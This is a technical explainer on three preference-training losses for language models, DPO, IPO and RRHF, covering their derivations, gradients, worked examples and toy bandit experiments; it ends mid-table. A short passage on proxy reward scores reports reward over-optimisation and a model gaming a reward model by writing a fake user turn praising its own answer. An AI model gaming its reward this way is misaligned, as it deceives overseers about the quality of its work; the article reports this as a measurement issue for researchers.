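# DPO, IPO and RRHF: three objectives for training language models on ranked human preferences

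## Background: learning from ranked answers without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO) and RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) are methods from 2023 for training a language model on human judgements about which of its answers are better. Each removes the reinforcement-learning stage of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Instead, a developer can minimise a loss function by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed collection of answers.

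Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text from the internet, and a likely continuation of a question is often a poor answer to it. The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses and training raises the likelihood the model gives to them. But good demonstrations take time to write. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues also pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) that likelihood training does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from minor ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pulls the model towards every demonstration, including bad ones. Judging which of two answers is better is usually quicker than writing a new one.

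### Collecting the preferences

Preference data start from a prompt, x. One or more models write two or more responses to it, and somebody picks the best. Each record usually contains the prompt, the preferred response y_w (for "winner") and the rejected response y_l (for "loser"). For their summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues showed paid labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. The summaries came from the model in training, earlier or competing models, and the person who wrote the post.

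Longer rankings give more data for the same reading time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt. They then trained on the pairs in each ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons.

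These judgements are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and in the summarisation project the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If a dataset has only one label per pair, a response that four in five people would choose can get the same label as one that everybody would choose. This loss of information matters a good deal for the choice between DPO and IPO.

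A machine can also rank the responses. A reward model is a network that gives a response a single number estimating how much people would like it, and sorting responses by that number produces a ranking of any length with almost no effort. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used this method in *RRHF*. For most of their experiments, they took the dataset's two responses to each prompt, sampled four more from the model they were about to train, and ranked all six with a publicly available reward model.

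### From choices to rewards

Nearly all of this work links rewards to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two rewards as follows:

p(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

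Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one answer has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time.

Two properties of the formula come up repeatedly. First, the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. Second, no finite difference gives a probability of 100%, although a difference of 4.6 gives 99%.

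Developers typically build a reward model by taking the SFT model, adding a layer that outputs one number, and training the whole model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. With the rewards of 2 and 1 above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller preferred the first answer and 1.31 if they preferred the second.

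### The probability of a response

The language model in training goes by the name of the policy, written π, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A model of this kind writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the prompt and everything before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

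log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01. Its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms, −0.693, −1.609 and −2.303, which is −4.605. Each further token adds a negative number or zero, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, however good they are. RRHF corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. DPO and IPO compare the full sum with the sum that a second model gives for the same tokens.

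That second model is the reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. Usually it is the SFT model.

### The standard pipeline, and what it costs

InstructGPT is the usual example of the full RLHF process. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, on labellers' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels, using the reward model to score the policy's outputs.

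That last stage maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the responses that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. With β at 0.1, a response that is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46, and needs that much extra reward to offset it.

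Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, whereas training on reward alone would collapse them onto one high-scoring kind of answer. It also keeps the responses close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on. A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and its scores for unfamiliar text can be badly wrong. When they gradually weakened the penalty, human ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. At the weakest penalties, its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is called over-optimisation, and the penalty is the main guard against it.

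The objective is sensible but difficult to optimise. The policy has to generate responses before they can be scored, and because text consists of discrete tokens, no gradient flows back through the sampling step. Developers therefore turned to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO samples responses, scores them, and slightly raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected, while limiting how far each update can go. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected result.

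Standard PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reward model, the value model and the reference model. Yuan and colleagues criticized this, along with the many settings to tune for update size, reward design and the estimate of what counts as better than expected. Training is also online, meaning that responses must be sampled throughout from the policy as it changes. Stiennon and colleagues reported about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement-learning stage of a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which was small even by 2023 standards.

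Best-of-n sampling already offered a way to use a reward model without reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This works well and needs no further training, but the model must generate n responses to every user's question. Yuan and colleagues developed RRHF to move that extra computation from use to training.

### RRHF, DPO and IPO in order of publication

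RRHF was the first of the three, published in April 2023 by researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University. Earlier work on automatic summarisation had used a ranking loss to train models to give better summaries higher probability, and RRHF applies the same idea to chat responses. It scores each response by its length-corrected log-probability under the policy. One term of the loss penalises any pair that these scores put in the wrong order, and a second term is plain SFT on the best response in the group. RRHF uses no reference model or KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues argued that the penalty serves no purpose when the responses are sampled before training begins. Most of their experiments still use a reward model to rank the responses.

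DPO followed in May 2023. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), most of them at Stanford University, kept the KL-penalised objective above. The best policy for a given reward has a known formula, which they rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a loss on preference pairs that contains only the policy and the reference model, with no separate reward model to train and nothing to sample during training. DPO became by far the best known of these methods. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, notes that a similar method, SLiC-HF, came out slightly earlier that month but never caught on, which he puts down to "a combination of luck and effectiveness".

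RRHF, like DPO, trains on rankings without reinforcement learning. People often call it a variant of DPO, but it is one only in that loose sense, because RRHF is older and its loss does not derive from the RLHF objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) more accurately lists it among the methods concurrent with DPO.

IPO was a direct response to DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, released in October 2023, five months after DPO. Their objection concerns datasets in which each pair has only one label. If one response always beats another in the data, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite difference in reward, and a KL penalty of any finite strength cannot offset it. They therefore dropped the Bradley–Terry assumption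 and had the policy maximise the probability of being preferred, which can never exceed 1. The "I" in IPO stands for "identity" because the objective uses this probability unchanged, whereas DPO in effect passes it through a function that has no upper limit.

All three methods are offline in their standard form, meaning the responses are fixed before training starts. They are also much lighter to run than PPO. RRHF needs one or two models during training, while DPO and IPO need the policy and the reference model. According to Lambert, computing the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance halves peak memory use.

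### Measures and datasets

The most common measure in this literature is the win rate, which is how often a judge picks the trained model's response over one from a fixed baseline for the same prompt. A win rate of 50% means the judge favors neither overall. Win rates from different papers are hard to compare because the baselines differ. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest SFT model, while Rafailov and colleagues used human-written summaries for one task and the dataset's own preferred responses for another.

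The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, a strong language model. Rafailov and colleagues mostly used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and checked its judgments against people's. On summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 67% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other (65%), though both figures show that judges often disagreed about which summary was better. The researchers also found that GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did unless they prompted it to consider conciseness.

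The proxy reward score is the average score that a reward model gives to the trained model's responses. It is called a proxy because the reward model only stands in for people. Rewards have no natural zero, so a score of −1 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same reward model. The score can also be gamed. A model might invent a user who praises its answer, so Yuan and colleagues cut off each response at the point where the model began to write the user's next turn. In one artificial task, making film reviews positive, Rafailov and colleagues knew the true reward because a sentiment classifier had generated the preferences. This let them plot reward against KL divergence and see how much reward each method gained for a given distance from the reference model.

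Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts a text. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The three-token response above has a perplexity of 4.6, equivalent to choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity is a sign that a response is fluent and ordinary, but the response can still be useless.

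Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on public tests of reading, knowledge or reasoning. It shows whether preference training has damaged abilities the model already had. Ouyang and colleagues had already seen scores on some of these tests fall during RLHF, and recovered much of the loss by mixing in further training on ordinary pre-training text.

Three preference datasets recur. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset holds about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each ending in two responses and a label for the one the person preferred. The Reddit TL;DR preference dataset, released by Stiennon and colleagues, contains 64,832 comparisons of summaries. They kept only posts whose original writers had included a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the judgements. UltraFeedback is later and larger in scope, with four responses from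 different models to each of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored the responses, so a model trained on them learns GPT-4's preferences, and human preferences only indirectly.

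## How the three losses work on a pair of answers

DPO, IPO and RRHF each turn a preference record (x, y_w, y_l) into a number, the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the policy to make that number smaller. In DPO and IPO the loss depends on one quantity, the log-ratio gap:

h = log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

The first term is the change in the preferred response's log-probability since training began, and the second is the same change for the rejected response. The policy starts identical to the reference model, so the gap h starts at 0. When h is 3, training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e³, or about 20.

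### DPO: turning the RLHF objective into a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues began with the KL-penalised RLHF objective. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so for one prompt they combine into a single average:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. The reward then appears as −r/β, which is the same as −log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

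minimise E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the product in the denominator. The only obstacle is that the product is not a probability distribution, since its values over all possible responses do not add up to 1. Dividing by their total fixes this. The total has a name from physics, the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

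The rescaled product is a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy π does not affect Z(x), and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so the best policy is π*.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 2 and 1. With β at 1, the best policy makes the first response e times as likely as the second, a split of 73% to 27%. With β at 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and with β at 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1.

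This formula was already well known, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 responses of exactly ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt and so is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is β times the log-ratio gap of π*, and the model's probability that people prefer y_w is σ(βh). The last step puts the policy in training in place of π* and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, just as a developer would when training a reward model:

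DPO loss = −log σ(βh)

The term β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] acts as the reward in this loss, so it is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that using this form loses no generality, because every reward function is equivalent to exactly one of this form, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent here if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, since they then predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy.

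DPO also depends less on the Bradley–Terry assumption than the derivation suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even if people's choices do not follow that model, as long as some finite reward function fits the data best. That policy is then the best one for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, which may be a poor summary of what people want. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended the result to a family of losses that replace the logistic function with another function of βh. They also cautioned that such arguments concern the exact global minimum of the loss, which a real training run may not reach.

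The DPO loss needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The published code is a few lines long. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. For datasets with no matching SFT model, they made a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which brought it closer to the text in the dataset.

### IPO: a win rate in place of a reward

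Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote their objective in terms of preference probabilities, with no reward in it. They called the general form Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO:

maximise E[Ψ(p(y beats y′ | x))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from a second distribution, μ, which represents the source of the dataset's responses. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function.

RLHF and DPO correspond to choosing the log-odds as Ψ, Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)]. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, so raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds about 0.7 to its log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and this problem prompted IPO.

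IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so the first term of its objective is the policy's win rate against μ, and each percentage point counts equally. The objective is the same as RLHF's, except that the reward is g(y), the average probability that y beats a response from μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO this way, with the reference model as μ. The win rate depends on the responses sampled from μ, so the best policy does too. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO because its solution separates the effect of these sampled responses from the effect of the reference model.

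Estimating g for every response and then running reinforcement learning would bring back all the costs that DPO removed. The closed-form solution from the DPO derivation still applies, however, with g in place of r and τ in place of β. Comparing its values for any two responses cancels the partition function as before:

h*(y, y′) = [g(y) − g(y′)]/τ

Here h*(y, y′) is the log-ratio gap of the best policy, with y in the place of the preferred response and y′ in the place of the rejected one. There is one such equation for each pair of responses, and the best policy satisfies them all. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treated this as a root-finding problem, and turned it into a loss by squaring the error in each equation and averaging:

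L(π) = E[(h(y, y′) − [g(y) − g(y′)]/τ)²]

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proves that the IPO loss has only one minimum, local or global, if the reference model and μ, the policy that generated the answers, can produce the same set of responses.

The values of g are still unknown. The dataset offers only a label I for each pair, equal to 1 if the labeller chose y and 0 if the labeller chose y′. IPO puts this label in place of the whole difference g(y) − g(y′):

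E[(h(y, y′) − I/τ)²]

The two losses differ only by a constant, even though the average label for a given pair is the probability that y beats y′, which generally differs from g(y) − g(y′). When both squares are expanded, the only differing term that involves the policy is h times the target. Because h is a quantity for y minus the same quantity for y′, and both responses are drawn independently from μ, the errors on individual pairs cancel over the dataset. The term therefore has the same average in both losses, which is 1/τ times the average of (2g(y) − 1) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

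Each record can also count twice. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the target for h is 1/τ. With the order reversed, the label is 0 and the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is ½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²], and apart from a constant this equals:

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

When τ is 0.1, the two orders of a pair have targets of 10 and 0, and the value that minimizes the total squared error is 5. IPO is therefore an ordinary least-squares regression in which every pair has the same target.

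The gap h settles at a lower value when labellers disagree. Suppose a dataset contains the same pair many times, and 80% of the labels favour the first response. IPO's target for the first response's gap is then 5 in 80% of the records and −5 in the rest, and the least-squares solution is the average over all the records, 3. With β at 0.1, DPO would settle where σ(βh) = 0.8, at a gap of about 13.9. If all the labels agree, IPO settles at 5 and DPO has no finite solution.

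Papers scale this loss differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their settings. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiplied the squared error by τ, while *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) leaves that factor out. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the loss as (βh − 1/2)², which has the same target if β equals τ. Tang and colleagues used (βh − 1)², whose target is 1/β, so their β must be twice τ to give the same target. A setting of 0.1 means a target of 10 in Tang and colleagues' paper and 5 in the other three.

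The target is also relative to the reference model, so reaching it does not guarantee that the policy ranks the pair correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability more than 1/(2τ) higher than the preferred one, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the rejected response higher. For example, if the reference model's log-probabilities are −26 for the preferred response and −18 for the rejected one, the rejected response leads by 8. Reaching a target of 5 reduces that lead to 3, which still makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one.

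### RRHF: putting the responses in order

The loss that Yuan and colleagues chose needs no derivation of this sort. It starts from the length-corrected log-probability of each response, written s:

s(y) = log π(y | x) / |y|

Here |y| is the number of tokens. For a single pair, the ranking loss is the amount by which the rejected response outscores the preferred one, or zero if it does not:

ranking loss = max(0, s(y_l) − s(y_w))

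A function that is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line is a hinge loss. An SFT loss on the best response completes the objective, and in a pair the best response is simply y_w:

RRHF loss = max(0, s(y_l) − s(y_w)) − log π(y_w | x)

This formula has no equivalent of β or τ and doesn't depend on any assumption about how likely people are to prefer one response to another. It uses only the order of the two responses, so a reward model that scores them 2.0 and 1.9 has the same effect as one that scores them 2.0 and −5.0.

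BRIO, the 2022 summarisation method behind this ranking loss, also required a better response to outscore a worse one by a margin that grew with the distance between them in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues removed the margin because they got good results without it and tuning it took time. Following a suggestion in the BRIO paper, they tried multiplying the ranking loss by 10 and by 100, but this gave worse results in preliminary experiments.

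The two parts of the RRHF loss are on different scales. The ranking loss uses an average over tokens, while the SFT loss in the published formula is a sum over tokens. For a response of 100 tokens, the SFT term pushes its log-probability up 100 times as hard as the ranking term does for one misordered pair. Yuan and colleagues add the two terms without weights, so the SFT term dominates the total for long responses. Code that averaged both terms over tokens would balance them more evenly.

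Among the other methods from 2023, SLiC-HF is the most similar to RRHF. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, both combine a hinge loss on log-probabilities with an SFT loss. But SLiC-HF keeps a margin, does not correct for length, and has an adjustable weight on the SFT term.

### How the gradients differ

A loss affects the policy only through its gradient, which determines the direction and size of each change to the model's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods by writing every update in the same form. Each response contributes ∇log π(y | x), the direction that makes that response more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient's size sets how strongly the update pushes, and its sign sets whether the push makes the response more or less likely. In plain SFT the coefficient is always 1.

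In this form, the DPO and IPO updates for one pair are:

DPO: βσ(−βh) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

IPO: 2(1/(2τ) − h) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

The brackets are identical. Both methods raise the preferred response and lower the rejected one, and they differ only in the coefficient in front.

DPO's coefficient contains σ(−βh), the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. At the start of training this is one half, so the coefficient is β/2. It rises towards β for pairs that the policy gets badly wrong and shrinks towards zero, without reaching it, for pairs that the policy already gets right. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 50, the coefficient is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important because, without it, raising the probability of one response and lowering that of the other could make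 the language model degenerate.

For IPO, the coefficient falls linearly as h grows. It reaches zero at the target and is negative beyond it, where the update makes the preferred response less likely and the rejected one more likely. Tang and colleagues argued that this gives IPO stronger built-in restraint than DPO for any given setting. Under DPO, a large gap keeps growing, but more slowly.

DPO and IPO therefore regularise with different strengths when β and τ are equal. Tang and colleagues showed this for small gaps by approximating each loss with a quadratic curve. The curve's minimum is at a gap of 2/β for DPO and 1/(2τ) for IPO, or 20 and 5 when both settings are 0.1. Under this approximation, IPO would need τ = 0.025 to match DPO with β = 0.1. The approximation is already rough at a gap of 20, so the conversion is only a starting point for tuning.

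The sizes of the coefficients differ even more. At a gap of zero, with both settings at 0.1, DPO's coefficient is 0.05 and IPO's is 10, or 1 with the extra factor of τ in the published loss. An optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, such as the RMSprop that Rafailov and colleagues used, removes much of this difference. The difference in scale still makes raw loss values useless for comparing the two methods.

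RRHF's update has two parts:

Ranking, if s(y_l) is greater than s(y_w): ∇log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − ∇log π(y_l | x)/|y_l|

SFT, always: ∇log π(y_w | x)

The coefficients in the ranking loss do not depend on the size of the mistake, so a rejected response that leads by 0.01 gets the same push as one that leads by 2. Once the scores are level, the ranking loss is zero and does not push the two responses any further apart. The SFT loss keeps raising the preferred response's probability whichever response scores higher, and would stop only if that probability reached 1.

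Response length also affects the three methods differently. The gap h sums the changes over every token, so a longer response can reach the same gap with a smaller change to each one. Suppose the rejected response keeps its probability, so the preferred response must account for all of IPO's target gap of 5. A ten-token response then needs its log-probability to rise by an average of 0.5 per token, while a 200-token response needs only 0.025. RRHF's ranking term compares per-token averages, so longer responses don't have this advantage there.

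### A worked example

This example uses two responses of ten tokens each, with β and τ both at 0.1. The reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18, so the rejected response is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under that model. The table shows the losses at the start of training and at two possible later states of the policy. A positive DPO or IPO coefficient means that the update widens the gap, and a negative one means that the update narrows it.

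| | Start | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability of preferred response | −20 | −18 | −25 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −18 | −22 | −28 |
| Log-ratio gap h | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.474 |
| DPO coefficient | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| IPO loss | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO coefficient | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| RRHF ranking loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| RRHF SFT loss | 20 | 18 | 25 |

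At the start, all three methods change the model in the same direction. RRHF scores the preferred response −2.0 and the rejected one −1.8, so the pair is in the wrong order and the ranking loss is 0.2.

Case A is the result a developer would hope for. The preferred response has gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one has lost 4, so h is 2 − (−4) = 6. Under the policy, the preferred response is now about 55 times as likely as the rejected one.

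DPO still widens the gap at this point, about 70% as strongly as it did at the start, because its implicit reward gives the preferred response only a 65% chance of being chosen (σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65), and that response is labeled as chosen. IPO's target is 5, so the policy has overshot by 1 and the update narrows the gap, even though the policy ranks the pair correctly. This depends on the choice of τ, and halving it to 0.05 would move the target to 10 and make the update widen the gap again. RRHF's scores are −1.8 and −2.2, which are in the right order, so only its SFT term is still active.

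In Case B both responses have become less likely. The log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 5 and that of the rejected one by 10, so h is −5 − (−10) = 5, which is IPO's target. The IPO loss and its gradient are therefore zero, although the policy is now 148 times less likely to write the preferred response. That response's average probability per token (the geometric mean) has dropped from 13.5% to 8.2%. DPO's loss is also lower than at the start, and its update still acts only to widen the gap. RRHF's SFT term has risen from 20 to 25. It is the only term in the three losses that has increased, and the only one that penalises the drop in the preferred response's probability.

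Because h is a difference, adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves it unchanged. A policy with log-probabilities of −15 and −18 also has h = 5 and gets the same DPO and IPO losses as Case B, yet it is 148 times more likely than the reference model to write the preferred response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes both methods for controlling the ratio between the two responses but not how far each response's own probability moves from the reference model.

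The derivations led to a single best policy close to the reference model, but real data cover too few responses to determine it. If the comparisons linked every possible response to every other, the gaps would fix all the ratios, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 would fix the rest. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gave an example with three possible responses and comparisons between only two of them. The loss determines the ratio of those two, while the third can take any share of the probability, so infinitely many policies achieve the same minimum. A real dataset has only a handful of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, it can go to text that no labeller has seen. A fall like the one in Case B is called likelihood displacement, and whether it happens in practice has to be measured.

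The table below sets out the three methods as they apply to a pair. The memory figures are for standard offline training.

| | DPO | IPO | RRHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model needed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Length normalisation | None | None | In the ranking term only |
| Preference model assumed | Bradley–Terry | None | None; uses only the order |
| When the push stops | Never, but it shrinks as h grows | At h = 1/(2τ); it reverses beyond that | Ranking term: at a tie or the right order. SFT term: only at a probability of 1 |
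| Models in memory | Two, or one with stored reference log-probabilities | Two, or one with stored reference log-probabilities | One; a second if a reward model scores new responses during training |

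## What theory and small bandit experiments say about regularisation

Both β and τ are meant to control how far the policy moves from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued that β cannot do this on the preference data that developers usually have, and they designed IPO so that τ could. Their argument concerns the exact minimum of each loss, and their evidence comes from toy problems with three or four possible responses.

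### When one response always wins

If every labeller prefers y_w to y_l, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the best policy divides this difference by β, but it remains infinite, so the best policy never produces y_l, however large β is.

The DPO loss has the same problem, because when all the labels for a pair agree, it keeps falling as the gap h widens, whatever the value of β. Changing β only changes the gap needed to reach a given loss. For example, a loss of 0.01 needs a gap of 46 when β is 0.1 and a gap of 4.6 when β is 1.

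Although people rarely agree this completely, a small sample of them often will. If 80% of people prefer y_w, three labellers will all pick it about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that some public datasets, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, have only two responses and one label per prompt. On such data, the policies that minimise the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model for any finite β.

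IPO has a finite solution in the same situation, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived for two responses with a uniform reference model and uniform sampling. IPO's reward for a response is its average chance of beating a sampled response. For y_w, half the samples are y_w itself, which counts as a 50% chance, and the other half are y_l, which it always beats, so its average is 0.75. The average for y_l is 0.25. The best policy then gives y_w a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.51 when τ is 10, 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.993 when τ is 0.1. When τ is 0.1, IPO is nearly as one-sided as DPO, but τ still controls how strongly the policy favours y_w.

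RLHF also uses Bradley–Terry rewards, so in theory it should fail in the same way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggested that it avoids this because the reward model underfits. The model outputs finite rewards where infinite ones would fit the labels best, and the KL penalty can offset finite rewards. DPO would lose this protection because it has no separate reward model. They ran no experiment to test this, and the explanation is incomplete, because a DPO policy is also a neural network trained for a limited time and could underfit too. They partly conceded this by noting that early stopping (ending training before the loss reaches its minimum) can also act as regularisation.

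Stopping DPO early to avoid its degenerate minimum, however, also removes the guarantee that DPO solves the RLHF problem. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, pointed out that the DPO derivation assumes training can reach any policy. Early stopping, limited model size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) all break that assumption, and Hu and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF can then have different best policies. In a test with three responses, they added the same penalty, a stand-in for weight decay, to both objectives. The two methods learned almost the same policy without the penalty, and the distance between their policies grew considerably as the penalty increased. Hu and colleagues expected the same difficulty for IPO, whose derivation makes the same assumption.

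### The bandit experiments

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses from a fixed set of options, and no choice changes the situation for the next. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used three responses, a, b and c, and no prompt. Their policy was three adjustable numbers, called logits, which a softmax function turned into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01. Each step used nine pairs drawn at random from the dataset, and they repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

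In the first dataset a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, once each. DPO put all its probability on a at every setting tested, while IPO kept meaningful probability on all three responses when τ was large. The IPO result can be checked by hand for a uniform reference model. The three log-probability gaps cannot all equal the target of 1/(2τ), because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The least-squares solution makes each of the two smaller gaps two-thirds of the target. This gives probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% when τ is 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% when τ is 0.1.

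Three comparisons can also form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mentioned this case but set it aside. DPO would work well here, because its loss is lowest at equal probabilities, so the policy would stay at the uniform reference model for every β. DPO's problem arises only when some response, or group of responses, has beaten others and never lost to them.

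The next experiment included a response, c, that never wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reported that DPO pushed the probability of c to zero at every setting, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. But the dataset printed in the conference paper cannot produce this result. It contains two comparisons: a beat b in one, and b beat a in the other. Both losses then depend only on the difference between the logits of a and b, so the gradient on the logit of c is zero. If the policy starts out uniform, both losses are already at their minimum, and c should keep its probability of one third.

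For DPO to eliminate c, c must have lost a comparison. Adding one win for b over c to the dataset would reproduce the reported pattern. DPO would split its probability between a and b, and IPO would leave c with 23% when τ is 1 and 0.3% when τ is 0.1. The printed dataset is therefore probably a mistake, and the main point still holds. It matters in practice because, with one label per pair, most rejected responses have never won a comparison. But the paper also describes c as an unobserved response, which is misleading because both losses directly push down only responses that have lost a comparison.

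The last experiment used four responses and known preference probabilities. The table gives the chance that the response in each row beats the one in each column.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

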